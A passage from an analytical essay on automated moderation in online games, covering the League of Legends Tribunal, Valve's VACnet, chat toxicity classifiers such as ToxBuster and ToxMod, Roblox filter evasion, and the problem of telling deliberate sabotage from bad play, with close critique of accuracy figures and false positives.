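The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees built from random samples of the data. Blackburn and Kwak report its AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen punished player as more likely to be guilty than a randomly chosen pardoned one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored about 0.72 when it used only in-game performance, only reports or only chat, and 0.80 when it used all the features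 together. It was better at identifying cases in which an overwhelming majority had voted to pardon (0.88) than cases in which an overwhelming majority had voted to punish (0.75).

Their summary describes these results as telling guilty from innocent "about 80% of the time" and recognising clear innocence about 88% of the time. Neither figure is the share of verdicts the classifier got right. A program that predicted punishment every time would match 84% of the verdicts but have an AUC of 0.5.

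The most useful single feature was the tone of the accused player's chat, followed by the number of teammates who had reported the player for verbal abuse. Voters could see the reports, so their verdicts may partly have repeated the reporters' opinions. If so, the jury was a less independent check than it appeared, and a classifier trained on its verdicts would count the reporters' opinions a second time.

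Training on cases with overwhelming majorities produced the best classifier, even for predicting close votes. Blackburn and Kwak therefore suggested that software could decide clear cases and leave borderline ones to people. They thought it especially important to recognise innocent players, because a wrongly punished player may quit the game, while a guilty player who escapes punishment will either reform or come back to the Tribunal.

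They also tested whether a classifier trained in one region would work in another. One trained on North American cases did worse on Western European verdicts overall but found clear pardons there about equally well. They did not try it on Korean cases, where an English word list is useless. The test therefore covers two regions with similar verdicts and gives little evidence of whether a classifier could adapt to the Korean juries' different standards.

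Blackburn and Kwak argued that the classifier could replace the jury with no real loss of accuracy, since both reached about 80%. But the jury's 80% was how often it agreed with staff, while the classifier's 0.80 was an AUC for predicting the jury's verdicts. They did not compare the classifier with staff decisions. Even a classifier that matched the jury on 80% of cases might match the staff on as few as 60%, if it and the staff disagreed with the jury on different cases. More data could make the classifier better at predicting jurors' verdicts without correcting any of the mistakes jurors share.

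Blackburn and Kwak also expected offenders to adapt. A player could replace insults with sarcastic praise, or feed while doing just enough damage to look as if he were trying. They considered the second case a partial success, because a saboteur who has to help the team does less harm.

### Replay juries in Counter-Strike

Valve, which makes the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, went further and used a classifier and a jury on the same cases. Its Overwatch system, unrelated to Blizzard's game of that name, shows experienced players replays of matches in which someone has been reported, and these jurors decide whether that player broke the rules. Cheating leaves more visible evidence than abuse or sabotage, and a replay lets jurors watch the conduct itself instead of reading a scoreboard.

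VACnet is a neural network that Valve trained on these verdicts to detect software that aims automatically. John McDonald, a Valve programmer, described it in a March 2018 conference talk, reported in PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. For each shot, the network receives the movement of the player's view from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. One shot proves little, so it uses 140 shots from a stretch of eight rounds to estimate how likely a human juror would be to convict. Checking all 600,000 daily matches took about 1,700 processors.

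Cases that players submitted led to a conviction 15% to 30% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for cases that VACnet submitted. In a two-against-two mode where Valve had introduced the network without announcing it, the rate reached 99% before cheaters adapted.

The low rate for players is consistent with the evidence from Call of Duty, where moderators found grounds for action in only a small minority of the reports they reviewed. The Tribunal's juries, by contrast, convicted most of the accused, partly because players reached the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports.

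VACnet's higher conviction rate shows that it was much better than players at finding cases that jurors would convict, but not that 80% to 95% of the accused were cheating. Valve had trained the network to predict convictions, so if jurors mistook exceptional aim for cheating, the network would learn to send them exceptional players and the jurors would convict them. *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*, an essay on the Harvard site D3, says the jurors had a very low rate of false convictions, but a conviction rate cannot confirm that. It also doesn't measure how many cheaters the network missed, and Valve could raise the rate by submitting only the most obvious cases.

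Valve kept sending jurors cases from player reports as well as from VACnet. If VACnet had chosen all the cases, jurors would have seen only the kinds of cheating it already recognised. Players report suspected cheating that the network misses, and when jurors convict in those cases, their verdicts become new training examples. McDonald said the network could evolve along with the jurors in this way. Regular retraining would also have passed any new mistakes the jurors made on to the network.

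### Why the Tribunal closed

Riot took the Tribunal offline in early 2014 for what it called temporary maintenance. It wanted to punish offenders faster and to let voters reward good behaviour. PCGamesN reported that Riot apologised for the delay nine months later, when its machine-learning system was already acting against racism, homophobia, sexism and death threats. Kotaku (2015) reported that Lin was still promising a new Tribunal in the spring of 2015. He said the old one needed replacing because it dealt only with punishment, gave feedback too late to change behaviour, and was available only in English. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the Korean Tribunal, which opened in November 2012 and had handled more than 220,000 cases by the following April, most of them with chat in Korean.

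Riot never released the new Tribunal. In 2018 it said the old one was not coming back any time soon because it had been slow and "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially while voters earned points. Staff had to move chat logs to a website and wait for enough people to vote, whereas the automated system needed only minutes. Riot published no error rate for either system, so its claim about accuracy cannot be checked. It acknowledged that the Tribunal had given players a sense of influence and had focused more on trolling and intentional feeding, which the automated system had not yet addressed to any great extent. The verdicts had helped Riot build chat models, but it had no equally capable replacement for the jury on the harder question of whether someone was playing badly on purpose.

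Rumours in 2020 that the Tribunal would return came from Riot's patent. PCGamesN had reported the Tribunal's closure long before, and SegmentNext (2020) described the patent as a newly suggested Tribunal. In *A new patent reveals the possible return of Tribunal*, Akib quoted the passage about 51% of 100 votes as evidence that the system was very likely to return. Riot had first filed that text in March 2012, when the original Tribunal was less than a year old.

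The closest Riot came to reviving the Tribunal was a trial in late 2022, in which selected members of its partnership programme could report players directly from high-ranked North American matches. Riot still made the decisions, so the selected members acted as witnesses rather than jurors. *Remember Tribunal?* (Ahn, 2022) states that after about a month, Riot had penalised 70% of the players reported in this way. This suggests that a few chosen witnesses can provide much better evidence than the general public, though Riot may also have examined their reports more closely.

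In 2026 Riot announced League of Legends Classic, which recreates the game as it was in 2013. One More Game (2026) lists a community voting system called The Council among the game's main features, but not the Tribunal. The same year, Riot began letting players in the main game vote to end a match, but only after software has confirmed the disruption, so this does not bring back the jury either.

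## Judging what players write and say

After the Tribunal ended, its verdicts were used to train software. Operators had started with lists of forbidden words, then moved to classifiers trained on human verdicts. Later they gave the software the surrounding conversation as well, and in the past few years they added speech.

An example shows how these methods differ. Two players in a shooter praise each other's aim for ten minutes, then one loses a duel to the other and types "ill kill you next round." Both players understand this as a joke, but out of context it looks like a death threat.

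### Word lists

A word filter checks one message at a time against a list of forbidden words and spelling patterns, then blocks the message, masks the forbidden part or records an offence. If "kill" is on the list, the filter stops the sample line, along with much of the tactical talk in any shooter. Taking the word off the list lets through both the sample line and a real death threat in the same words.

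Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, tested a commercial filter of this kind, CleanSpeak, on chat that people had already judged. In Ubisoft's shooter Rainbow Six Siege, the filter caught 29% of offending lines (its recall), and 67% of the lines it flagged were offending (its precision). In Ubisoft's sword-fighting game For Honor, recall was 39% and precision 66%. In the battle arena game Dota 2, recall was only 3%, which Yang and colleagues attributed to game slang and to short lines, averaging 2.4 words.

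### Classifiers trained on verdicts

A classifier learns from examples how strongly each word is associated with an offence. Riot applied machine learning to the Tribunal's votes to identify which words and behaviour players considered negative, according to SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015).

In a simplified version, the program takes each word and divides the share of punished players' files that contain it by the share of pardoned players' files that do. Suppose "kill" appears in 60% of punished files and 58% of pardoned ones. The ratio is 1.03, so the word barely changes the odds of guilt. An insult that appears in 12% of punished files and 3% of pardoned ones has a ratio of 4 and quadruples the odds. The program outputs a probability of guilt, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger a penalty.

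The main weakness of such training data is that Tribunal defendants were not typical players, since juries punished about 84% of them. An insult that quadruples the odds of guilt would raise the chance from 84% to 95% for a defendant, but only from 2% to about 8% for a player in an ordinary match if 2% of players there offend. A classifier trained on the Tribunal's cases would punish far too readily in ordinary matches unless its makers corrected for this difference. The verdicts also did not mark which line of chat had decided the case.

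Language also varies from place to place and changes over time. General-purpose classifiers did little better than the word filter on game chat. Perspective API, which Google built for online comments, caught 24% of the offending lines in Rainbow Six Siege. When Yang and colleagues trained a version of their own detector on Rainbow Six Siege chat, it scored 85 out of 100 on that game and 89 on For Honor, but 60 on comments from news sites. They attribute the drop to both the setting and the age of the data, since the news comments were several years older. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, but either would hurt a model that still relied on verdicts from before 2014.

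### The rest of the conversation

ToxBuster, the detector in that experiment, was an early attempt to judge a line of chat in the context of the lines before it. Ubisoft's researchers collected 95,612 lines from 1,392 Rainbow Six Siege matches in 2021 and 99,371 lines from 5,340 For Honor matches in 2022. They favoured matches with a lot of chat or with a reported player. Three people labelled each line as one of eight kinds of offence, such as threats, insults or spam, or as no offence. The majority decided the label, and ties went to the more severe category.

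The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54 for Rainbow Six Siege and 0.47 for For Honor, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often found it hard to tell hate, threats and other offensive text apart.

ToxBuster is built on BERT, a 2018 language model, and processes each new line with as much of the earlier chat as the model can fit. Each word is labelled with its author, the author's team, and whether the message went to the team or to everyone. ToxBuster then outputs a probability for each kind of offence. It can therefore use the friendly exchange before the sample line as evidence, but it cannot connect the line with the duel the player has just lost, because its input contains no match events.

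Adding the conversation raised average precision on Rainbow Six Siege modestly, from 77% to 82%. Speaker labels brought it to 83%, with recall at 84%. These averages overstate how well ToxBuster detects offending lines, because they include the harmless lines, which made up 68% of the sample and were the easiest to classify. The figures for CleanSpeak evidently cover only offending lines. A rough recalculation for offending lines alone, based on ToxBuster's results in each category, gives a recall of about 74% and a precision of about 81%, still far better than the word filter.

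By the same recalculation, ToxBuster flags about 8% of harmless lines. Wrong flags would make up a larger share of all flags in ordinary chat, which contains less abuse than the sample. If 5% of lines were offensive, ToxBuster would rightly flag 37 lines in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 77.

Threats were its weakest category in Rainbow Six Siege. It identified 23% of them, and only 32% of the lines it labelled as threats were threats. Yang and colleagues also warn that it may rate phrases as neutral that would be threats in everyday speech, because they are normal in games. That would keep it from flagging the sample line, but it would also miss some real threats.

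### Flagged players whom nobody had reported

An operator can reduce wrong flags by acting only when the software is nearly certain, but the software then misses more offensive text. Tests of ToxBuster used settings at which 90%, 99% and 99.9% of flagged text was offensive. At the 90% setting, it caught 67% of spam but only 14% of hate and harassment, 1% of insults and almost no threats. Given how common each offence was in the sample, nearly nine in ten of the lines it caught were spam.

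Yang and colleagues then ran ToxBuster on a week of Rainbow Six Siege and compared the players it flagged with those reported by other players. About 5% of players had been reported for chat, and 26% had been reported for any reason. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Precision setting | Players flagged | Flagged among chat-reported players | Flagged among all others | Flagged players with no chat report | Flagged players with no report at all |
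|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.5% | 82.1% | 26.4% | 85% | 50% |
| 99% | 11.6% | 51.1% | 9.4% | 76% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 7.9% | 41.3% | 6.0% | 71% | 36% |

The 82% is the share of reported players whom ToxBuster flagged. This is a form of recall, though Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign of high precision from the players' point of view. Judged by players' reports, precision at that setting was about 15%.

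The other 85% were not necessarily innocent. Most witnesses never report anything, and Rainbow Six Siege then allowed only one reason per report, so a player who both abused and sabotaged a team might have been reported only for the sabotage. Many of the flagged players may have done nothing worse than spam. Others were probably flagged by mistake, because a player who types many lines has many chances of a wrong flag. At the 90% setting, ToxBuster flagged 5.4% of lines, and a tenth of those were harmless. If errors were independent, someone who typed 50 lines in a week would have about a 24% chance of at least one wrong flag.

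At the strictest setting, chat-reported players were seven times as likely as others to have a flag, compared with three times at the 90% setting. Yang and colleagues suggest automatic action against players who have been both flagged by the software and reported by another player, and they advise against leaving moderation entirely to the model. Requiring both is sensible because a program and an angry teammate are less likely to make the same mistake than two teammates are.

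ToxBuster's developers also examined 100 of its wrong flags and 100 of its misses. Only a quarter of the wrong flags were on clearly harmless text, while 42% were on sexual remarks that bordered on harassment. Of the misses, 65% were misspelled abuse.

### What got through on Roblox

Misspelling matters most where the filter protects children from strangers. Roblox, a platform of user-made games, has about 144 million daily users, many of them under 18. It checks billions of messages a day and replaces forbidden text with hash marks before other players see it.

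Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied that filter without the company's help. Roblox offers no way to download chat, so they recorded the chat window in public sessions of four popular games, for a week in each game and age setting, and used text recognition to extract the messages. The method recovered 92% of messages in a check against hand transcripts. They collected about 2 million messages from 105,214 players.

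About 88,000 of those messages, or 4.3%, contained hash marks. Nobody outside Roblox can see the words underneath, so the study could not count how many harmless messages, possibly including the sample line, the filter had masked. The filter does mask some ordinary facts, such as a player's first name or home city, whose danger depends on who is asking.

To find harm that the filter missed, the researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines and had a language model pick out suspicious ones for people to read. The reviewers confirmed 322 of the 440 blocks they examined. They found grooming (winning a child's trust in order to exploit the child), sexual propositions, racist abuse, threats, talk of self-harm and attempts to move a conversation to another app. The filter usually replaced profanity with hash marks, but it often missed harm that built up over a conversation, because a question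 about age, a compliment and a request for a username can each look innocent alone. It also sometimes masked one word of an insult but left the surrounding lines, which made the meaning plain.

These findings show what kinds of harm escaped but not how much, because the researchers read a selection of suspicious blocks and use their counts to compare categories, not as estimates. They also defined harm broadly, including mild swearing and any exchange of account names.

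Researchers studying evasion read 12,612 messages from 94 Roblox players whom the filter had masked at least seven times. These players changed spellings, swapped words for coded ones, spread a message over several lines, or tried one variant after another until something passed. The hash marks that replaced blocked text helped them by showing immediately which wording had failed. How common evasion is among Roblox players remains unknown, because the sample included only people whom the filter had repeatedly masked.

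### Newer language models

Before choosing a model to sort the chat, Kaushik and Hasan compared four on 1,967 English blocks that two people had labelled, 287 of them as unsafe. The best was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to run. With worked examples in its instructions, it found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. It labelled 74% of all blocks correctly, while a program that called every block safe would have labelled 85% correctly.

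The scoring is partly to blame. The model's four labels ran from "absolutely safe" to "absolutely unsafe", and the researchers counted even "possibly safe" as a flag. When they later read a selection of the blocks labelled "absolutely unsafe", they found that 73% were unsafe. They also used only models they could run on their own computers, to avoid sending children's chat to outside companies. The result is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable.

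A language model given the whole conversation and a description of the match could probably recognise the sample line as a joke. That would cost more than matching words, and Kaushik and Hasan doubt that an operator could afford to follow every conversation continuously. They propose using simple rules to catch altered spellings, and slower models, perhaps with human help, to check players whose messages the filter has already masked many times.

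### Speech

Voice chat adds a step because software must first turn sound into something it can classify. Call of Duty uses ToxMod, made by the American company Modulate. ToxMod transcribes a player's speech, detects the emotion and volume of the voice, and estimates what the speaker intends. Machine-learning models then assign the clip to a type of harm. If a player laughs while saying the sample line, ToxMod has a clue that the typed version lacks. But a shout of excitement can sound like anger, and a mistake in the transcript carries over into the judgement.

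Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, began using ToxMod in North America on 30 August 2023 and extended it to most of the world on 10 November, with the launch of Modern Warfare III. In *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025) analysed a sample of 8.8 million players in 15.6 million matches from the month after that launch, or 207 million cases of one player in one match. ToxMod, which then handled only English, flagged 0.037% of those cases, about one in 2,700.

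The researchers used data from Activision and treated every flag from Modulate's ToxMod software as correct. The figure is therefore the rate at which ToxMod flagged abuse, which may differ from the rate at which abuse occurred. If ToxMod wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 innocent cases, it would produce about 20,700 false flags, more than a quarter of the roughly 77,000 flags in the data.

### Choosing whom to monitor

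Listening to everyone is expensive, and most of it turns up nothing. Morrier and colleagues asked how an operator could monitor fewer players and still catch most offences. They used a contextual bandit, a method that uses what it knows about each case in advance and learns as it runs where checking is likely to find offences. The name comes from the gambler who must find out which slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pay best while playing them.

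At the start of each match, the program estimates the probability that ToxMod would flag a given player. It uses eight facts, including skill, the presence of friends on the team, the number of matches in the session, and reports by or against the player in the last 24 hours. It then monitors the player if

estimated probability + δ × uncertainty > *c*

where *c* is the cost of monitoring on the same scale, and δ sets how much the operator values learning. Suppose *c* is 0.05% and δ is 2. A player with an estimate of 0.02% and an uncertainty of 0.005% scores 0.03%, so the program leaves that player alone. Another has an estimate of 0.03% but belongs to a rare type, with an uncertainty of 0.02%. That player scores 0.07%, and the program listens in order to learn. It updates its estimates at the end of each day.

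The researchers ran the method on the recorded data, hiding the result of every case the program chose not to monitor. They compared it with a simpler rule that monitors some players at random and keeps monitoring anyone it has caught.

| Share of cases monitored | Flagged cases found by the bandit | Flagged cases found by the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22% |
| 30% | 72% | 48% |
| 50% | 85% | 66% |

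Morrier and colleagues conclude that circumstances predict abuse better than a player's record does. This agrees with Riot's finding that most abusive chat comes from players who usually behave well. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the plan to reserve the best models for players with many masked messages. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate circumstances from record, because the bandit's eight facts include recent reports, which partly reflect a player's record, while the simpler rule used only the offences it had happened to catch.

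Playing with friends was the strongest predictor of a flag. Having at least one friend on the team multiplied the odds by about 4.8, other things being equal. People may behave worse among friends, or they may talk more, which the analysis did not control for. ToxMod may also mistake banter for abuse, in which case the bandit would direct even more monitoring at the players ToxMod wrongly flags.

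### Errors that fall on particular groups

Wrong flags are unevenly distributed. Of the 100 that Ubisoft's researchers examined, 21 mentioned racial groups in ways whose offensiveness was debatable, and another 12 contained racial terms that seemed offensive only because of the context. To reduce such errors, the researchers had chosen people to label the chat so that half belonged to a marginalised group, but they had not yet measured the remaining bias.

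*Banned for Being* (Manis, Enzer and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an American civil rights group, collects two dozen accounts of such errors from players, drawn from forums, social media and press coverage. One PlayStation user reported being suspended for a week for hate speech because their profile said "Uber gay". A Roblox player reported being banned for writing "I'm Jewish". A man from Mexico lost his account because his nickname, a common short form of Enrique, is spelled like an English slur for Jews. Others said they had been banned for responding to abuse, including one who had asked people not to make fun of mental illness.

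Such accounts cannot give an error rate, because they come from a search for complaints, the players may have left out part of what they said, and some of those who answered abuse had used insults themselves. The pattern is still credible because a word list would produce exactly these mistakes. An average error rate would not reveal them either. Suppose a filter flags every line containing "gay", and 70% of those lines are insults. Its precision is 70%, but many of the wrong flags fall on gay players talking about themselves.

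Manis and colleagues quote some of the companies' answers. Roblox told a player who appealed that "autistic" was a slur and hate speech, though the player had used it as a self-description. PlayStation's written policy says there are "no exceptions for using hateful language or slurs in any form", even when people reclaim a word used against them. A better classifier would not change that outcome, because the company chose the rule deliberately. The rule does keep abusers from escaping punishment by claiming they were joking.

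A more capable model will also apply a bad rule as written. Kaushik and Hasan instructed their language models to treat talk about being gay or lesbian as sexual content, and so as absolutely unsafe. When they checked 80 of the chosen model's blocks for sexual content, 41 were false alarms, the worst result of any category. They do not say how many of those concerned identity, but the instruction would have produced such errors even if the model had understood every line.

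### Heavier penalties in 2026

In 2026, with patch 26.5, Riot Games began banning League of Legends players from the game for severely abusive chat, which made the consequences of a misjudged message more serious. Riot distinguished hate speech, threats and severe aggression from ordinary rudeness, such as calling a teammate an idiot for not coming to help. Ordinary rudeness still brings a penalty if a player does it often enough. Riot also plans to let players report private messages, so that an abuser cannot continue there after a match.

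Judging how severe an offence is may be harder than recognising offensive chat. ToxBuster was much better at separating abuse from harmless chat than at separating threats from insults, and its human judges had the same trouble. Riot's models are newer and may do this far better. Riot justified the change by saying it was "confident in our detection models". Haas and Earnest promised that updated text models would produce fewer false positives, but these did not arrive until five patches later, so players banned in between were judged by a detector that made more mistakes than its replacement.

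Marvel Rivals, a team shooter from the Chinese company NetEase, toughened its rules in the autumn after a September update accidentally removed "Hate Speech" from the reasons players could choose when reporting someone. A huge rise in slurs followed, according to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals' creative director addresses hate speech controversy*. If so, players took the menu as a sign of what the company would punish, though anger over the mistake may also have made them notice slurs more.

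On 15 October NetEase announced harsher penalties for abuse in text and voice chat. The penalty depends on the nature and severity of the offence and on the player's record, and the company published a page explaining its speech rules, as DeFelice (2026) reports in *Marvel Rivals Toughens Penalties for Toxic Chat*. According to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals addresses the game's toxic speech problem*, NetEase said it respected players' right to express differing opinions but would not accept abuse merely because it is common in competitive games.

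Some players responded that the system flags friendly swearing, such as a curse used as a compliment, and asked for human review. Kicevski (2026) notes in *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation* that these are individual accounts, not a measure of how often the system errs. But penalties that grow with a player's record make each such error more serious, because a wrong flag that isn't overturned also lengthens the next ban. Players whose ordinary speech sets off the detector would build up a record fastest.

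## Telling sabotage from bad play

Unlike a chat log, which contains the offence itself, a match record shows only what happened to the characters. Suppose a League of Legends player finishes 1/12/2 (one kill, twelve deaths and two assists) and has done little damage. That player could be a saboteur, a beginner, a good player on a bad day, or someone whose unusual strategy failed. Software works best on conduct that the operator can penalise regardless of motive.

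### Leaving and standing still

Leaving is the simplest case to detect, since the server registers a lost connection, and Riot Games' software penalises the absence whatever caused it. Inactivity is harder because the player is still connected. A timer can count the seconds without a command, but a player can beat it by moving the character now and then. When Riot announced its new sabotage detector in 2025, it warned that running around in one's base still counts as being AFK. Enforcing that rule means measuring whether a player contributes anything, so someone must first decide what counts as a contribution.

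Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Exploratory Visual Analytics System for Griefer Identification in MOBA Games*, worked on such a measure with staff at Tencent, the Chinese company that owns Riot. Their review tool, GrieferLens, scores each player's positive contribution every 20 seconds and shows a reviewer when the score drops. In their example, the score was especially low between the 13th and 14th minutes, when the player wandered between the team's towers and base and stood for more than 20 seconds, for no apparent reason, in the fountain, where characters heal. A timer might well have missed this, but the score would also fall when a beginner stops to work out what to do next.

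Even inactivity can have several motives. Lee (2026), in *Predicting Trolling Behaviors Using In-Game Timeline Data*, trained decision trees on records of about 2.9 million League matches. The strongest predictor of going AFK was falling behind one's direct opponent in the first ten minutes. A player who stops at that point may be angry or may have given up. Lee cites interviews with university students, some of whom sabotaged lost games to finish sooner and start the next one, not to hurt anyone. Teammates who wanted to keep playing lose the chance whatever the motive, which is a good reason to penalise inactivity by its effect.

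Lee also studied players who weaken their own characters by swapping expensive items for cheaper ones. The best predictor of this behavior was a lead in gold around the 30th minute. Lee suggests that these players may be protesting against teammates or trying to save time, but acknowledges having no direct evidence of intent. Some of the swaps may instead be part of normal play. A character has room for only six items, so a rich player with no space left sometimes sells a finished item to build another, holding cheap components in the meantime. Players with a lead in gold run out of space first. If the study counted such swaps, it labeled some ordinary players as trolls.

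### Saboteurs with normal statistics

Simple rules also catch the crudest feeding. *ActorLens* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the operator of League of Legends: Wild Rift, the mobile version of the game, had already automated the detection of inactivity and of players who run at enemy towers in order to die. Saboteurs then turned to subtler methods that a rule counting deaths or damage would miss. Some kept normal totals of kills, deaths and assists but stayed away from the fights that decided the match. Others did plenty of damage, but only to opponents who hardly mattered.

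Inspectors could still recognise these players by watching the replay, which took about 20 minutes a match. Jin and colleagues built ActorLens, which lets an inspector compare a match with the same player's earlier matches and with other people's matches on the same character. Comparing players with their own past protects those who always die a lot, but it also hides habitual saboteurs and makes a bad day look suspicious. Comparing them with other people exposes habitual saboteurs, but it also flags beginners and experimenters, who play the character differently from most people. Using both comparisons helps, but a good player trying a strange strategy for the first time will look odd in either.

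Obstructing a teammate may not show up in the totals. Players do it through where and when they position their characters, and often through signals such as pings, the alerts they place on the map. In *The Pleasure(s) of Griefing*, Gavagnin, Kato and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that extracts pings, chat and positions from recordings of League matches and lines them up in time. A burst of question-mark pings where a teammate has just died is a common way to blame that teammate. But Gavagnin and colleagues stress that the same signals can be hostile, strategic or playful depending on the moment, so their program finds episodes and leaves people to interpret them.

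Chen and colleagues divided the work between software and people in a similar way. Their experts named six kinds of griefing: inactivity, feeding, refusing to take part, and taking over a teammate's lane, position or jungle (the area between the lanes, where players kill monsters for gold). Because no standard criterion existed, they wrote rules loose enough to miss at most 10% of griefers and left the decision to a reviewer. With GrieferLens, a review took about five minutes instead of 25. At that speed, if rules flagged one in a hundred of League's roughly 2.7 million daily matches (the 2016 figure), the reviews would still occupy about 280 people working eight hours a day.

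The reviewers agreed with one another, but they may have shared an assumption. By convention, a League team sends one player to the top lane, one to the middle, a "jungler" to roam between the lanes, and a pair to the bottom, where the "support" protects a fragile partner who needs time to grow strong. GrieferLens's main example is a support who killed monsters alone in the enemy's jungle while the other four lost the final fight. The reviewer took this as clear evidence of malice. The reviewer may have been right, but a support who believed that raiding the enemy's jungle wins matches would have produced the same record.

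### The AdellaideSkyhart case

In November 2016, League of Legends players learned that Riot had suspended a player called AdellaideSkyhart for two weeks and threatened a permanent ban. Donaldson (2017), in *I Predict a Riot*, reconstructs the case and the argument that followed. AdellaideSkyhart queued as a support and picked Singed, a sturdy character who leaves a trail of poison gas. Then, instead of protecting the bottom-lane partner, the player roamed the map, stole resources in enemy territory and disrupted the opponents' plans. AdellaideSkyhart was clearly trying to win, but took no account of what the rest of the team wanted.

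Riot told the player that staff had audited the account by hand. It wrote that picking Singed as a support was not an offence in itself, but refusing to work with teammates was, and that "your teammates do not want you to play Singed Support". It recommended using the strategy only with friends who did not mind. Both sides could cite Riot's reporting guide at the time, which listed departures from the "metagame", the players' shared conventions about who does what, as acceptable, but "not focusing on the team aspect of the game" as reportable.

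Donaldson calls the strategy "greed play", a term that Foo and Koivisto coined in 2004 for conduct that benefits only the person doing it but is not meant to disrupt others. In grief play, the player intends the disruption. The distinction is useful because it separates players who want to spoil a match from those who are willing to spoil it for others in order to win their own way. The term does not fit League perfectly, because all five teammates gained if the strategy worked, although the abandoned partner probably had a miserable time first.

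In Donaldson's account of the Reddit debate, whose main post drew almost 8,000 comments, most of the disagreement was about what teammates owe one another. Defenders argued that the rules allowed unconventional play, that somebody has to try new strategies, and that Riot did not ban people who played popular characters badly. One critic replied that players had been choosing their positions before each ranked match since early 2016, so anyone who queued as a support had agreed to act as one. Another objected that four strangers should not have to take part in someone else's experiment.

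The critics' point about the queue is stronger because it rests on a choice the player had made, not on whether the strategy was any good. Software could even apply a test based on this point, such as measuring how much of the match a support spends near their partner. But good supports also leave their lane to help elsewhere, so a strict test would catch them too. Better detection could not have settled the case, since both sides could accept that AdellaideSkyhart wanted to win. The operator first has to decide whether trying to win is a complete defence, and in 2016 Riot decided that it is not.

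### Recognising offenders by how they play

Researchers have also tried to identify toxic players from their general habits rather than particular acts. *For Honor, for Toxicity* (Salimov, Harteveld and colleagues, 2021) compared almost 1,800 For Honor players whom Ubisoft's staff had punished with players they had not punished. The features included the types of match a person played, how many matches they abandoned, how much they stood still, walked, ran or sprinted, how well they performed and how they used chat. Salimov and colleagues used random forests, as Blackburn and Kwak had for the Tribunal, training them on 80% of the data and testing them on the rest.

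Mizzi's *Fighting Toxic Online Game Behaviour* describes a program that distinguished punished from unpunished players with 95% accuracy. For punished players, it identified whether the penalty was a warning or a ban with 85% accuracy, and whether the offence was offensive behaviour or gaining an unfair advantage with 87.5% accuracy. Punished players ran more, scored lower, played fewer practice matches and spent far more time in matches against computer-controlled opponents.

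Neither of those two kinds of offence is sabotage, so the study is at best indirect evidence that software can recognise it. The features also include chat activity and abandoned matches, which are close to being offences themselves. The more serious problem with using such a program for penalties is that it also relies on harmless habits, such as playing against the computer, so an innocent person with the same habits as past offenders would look guilty.

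Even a highly accurate program could flag more innocent players than offenders, because offenders are rare. If 2% of players offended and the program correctly classified 95% of offenders and 95% of everyone else, it would flag 490 innocent people for every 190 offenders. Georgios Yannakakis, one of the researchers, told Mizzi that the program should assist community managers and that people should make the final decision. The program could reasonably help managers choose whose matches to look at first.

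### Riot's detector

Riot needed to penalize players for what they did in particular matches. In May 2020, after the former professional player Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani led a public complaint about the state of ranked play, Riot promised better automated detection. One challenge was distinguishing griefers from players having a bad game, according to WIN.gg's *Riot shares plans to end game-ruining behavior in League of Legends*.

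Simon Hofverberg, a Swedish streamer who plays as Thebausffs, became the standard example of how hard this was. He takes so many risks that he often dies repeatedly, but he reached the highest rank in League of Legends that way, as Mein-MMO's *Twitch streamer plays so recklessly that he accidentally gets banned from LoL* explains. Riot's older detector banned him for intentional feeding after he finished two matches 4/10/3 and 4/15/0, although he had done the most damage on his team, according to Sportskeeda's *League of Legends streamer Thebausffs gets banned, then unbanned following backlash*. Riot lifted the ban, and Mark Yetter, then its gameplay design director, said that automated detection did 90% of the work and support staff corrected its mistakes, as Chapman reports in *LoL Fans Furious At Riot Games After Thebausffs Is Banned For 'Feeding'*.

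For a few patches in early 2025, the replacement ran on live matches and flagged players without penalising them, while Riot adjusted it to remove false positives. Riot did not explain how it decided which flags were false, though someone presumably had to examine the matches. It also chose not to punish anyone retroactively for what these tests found. Saboteurs went unpunished as a result, but the alternative was to ban people based on flags from a program that Riot was still correcting.

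Riot Games released the detector with patch 25.9. Later that year it reported a tenfold rise in daily bans, as it had expected from its tests, but gave no daily totals. If the bans were deserved and the amount of sabotage had not changed, the old detector had been missing about nine in ten of the players the new one caught. But some of the rise probably comes from a broader definition of the offence. The new system also covers conduct that makes a match miserable without necessarily losing it, and Riot gave the example of a teammate who follows the jungler around all game.

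With ten times as many bans, Riot needed a much more accurate detector to keep the number of mistaken bans from rising. If one ban in a hundred was a mistake before the change, only one in a thousand could be afterward. Mistakes became more public too, because the notices that name offenders to the players who reported them also name wrongly banned players as saboteurs.

What counts as normal play also depends on the version of the game. According to GRYOnline.pl's *Graczy LoL Classic zaczęły dopadać absurdalne bany, a moderacja nie widzi problemu*, testers of League Classic, a recreation of the game as it was in 2013, complained in July 2026 of bans for innocent play, and the explanation offered was that Riot was running new systems on an old game.

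### Secret criteria

Riot publishes its penalties for leaving in detail, which does little harm because the only way to avoid them is to stay and play. It keeps its criteria for sabotage, which it calls the "special sauce", secret so that saboteurs cannot stop just short of meeting them. The only hints are remarks such as the warning about running around in base.

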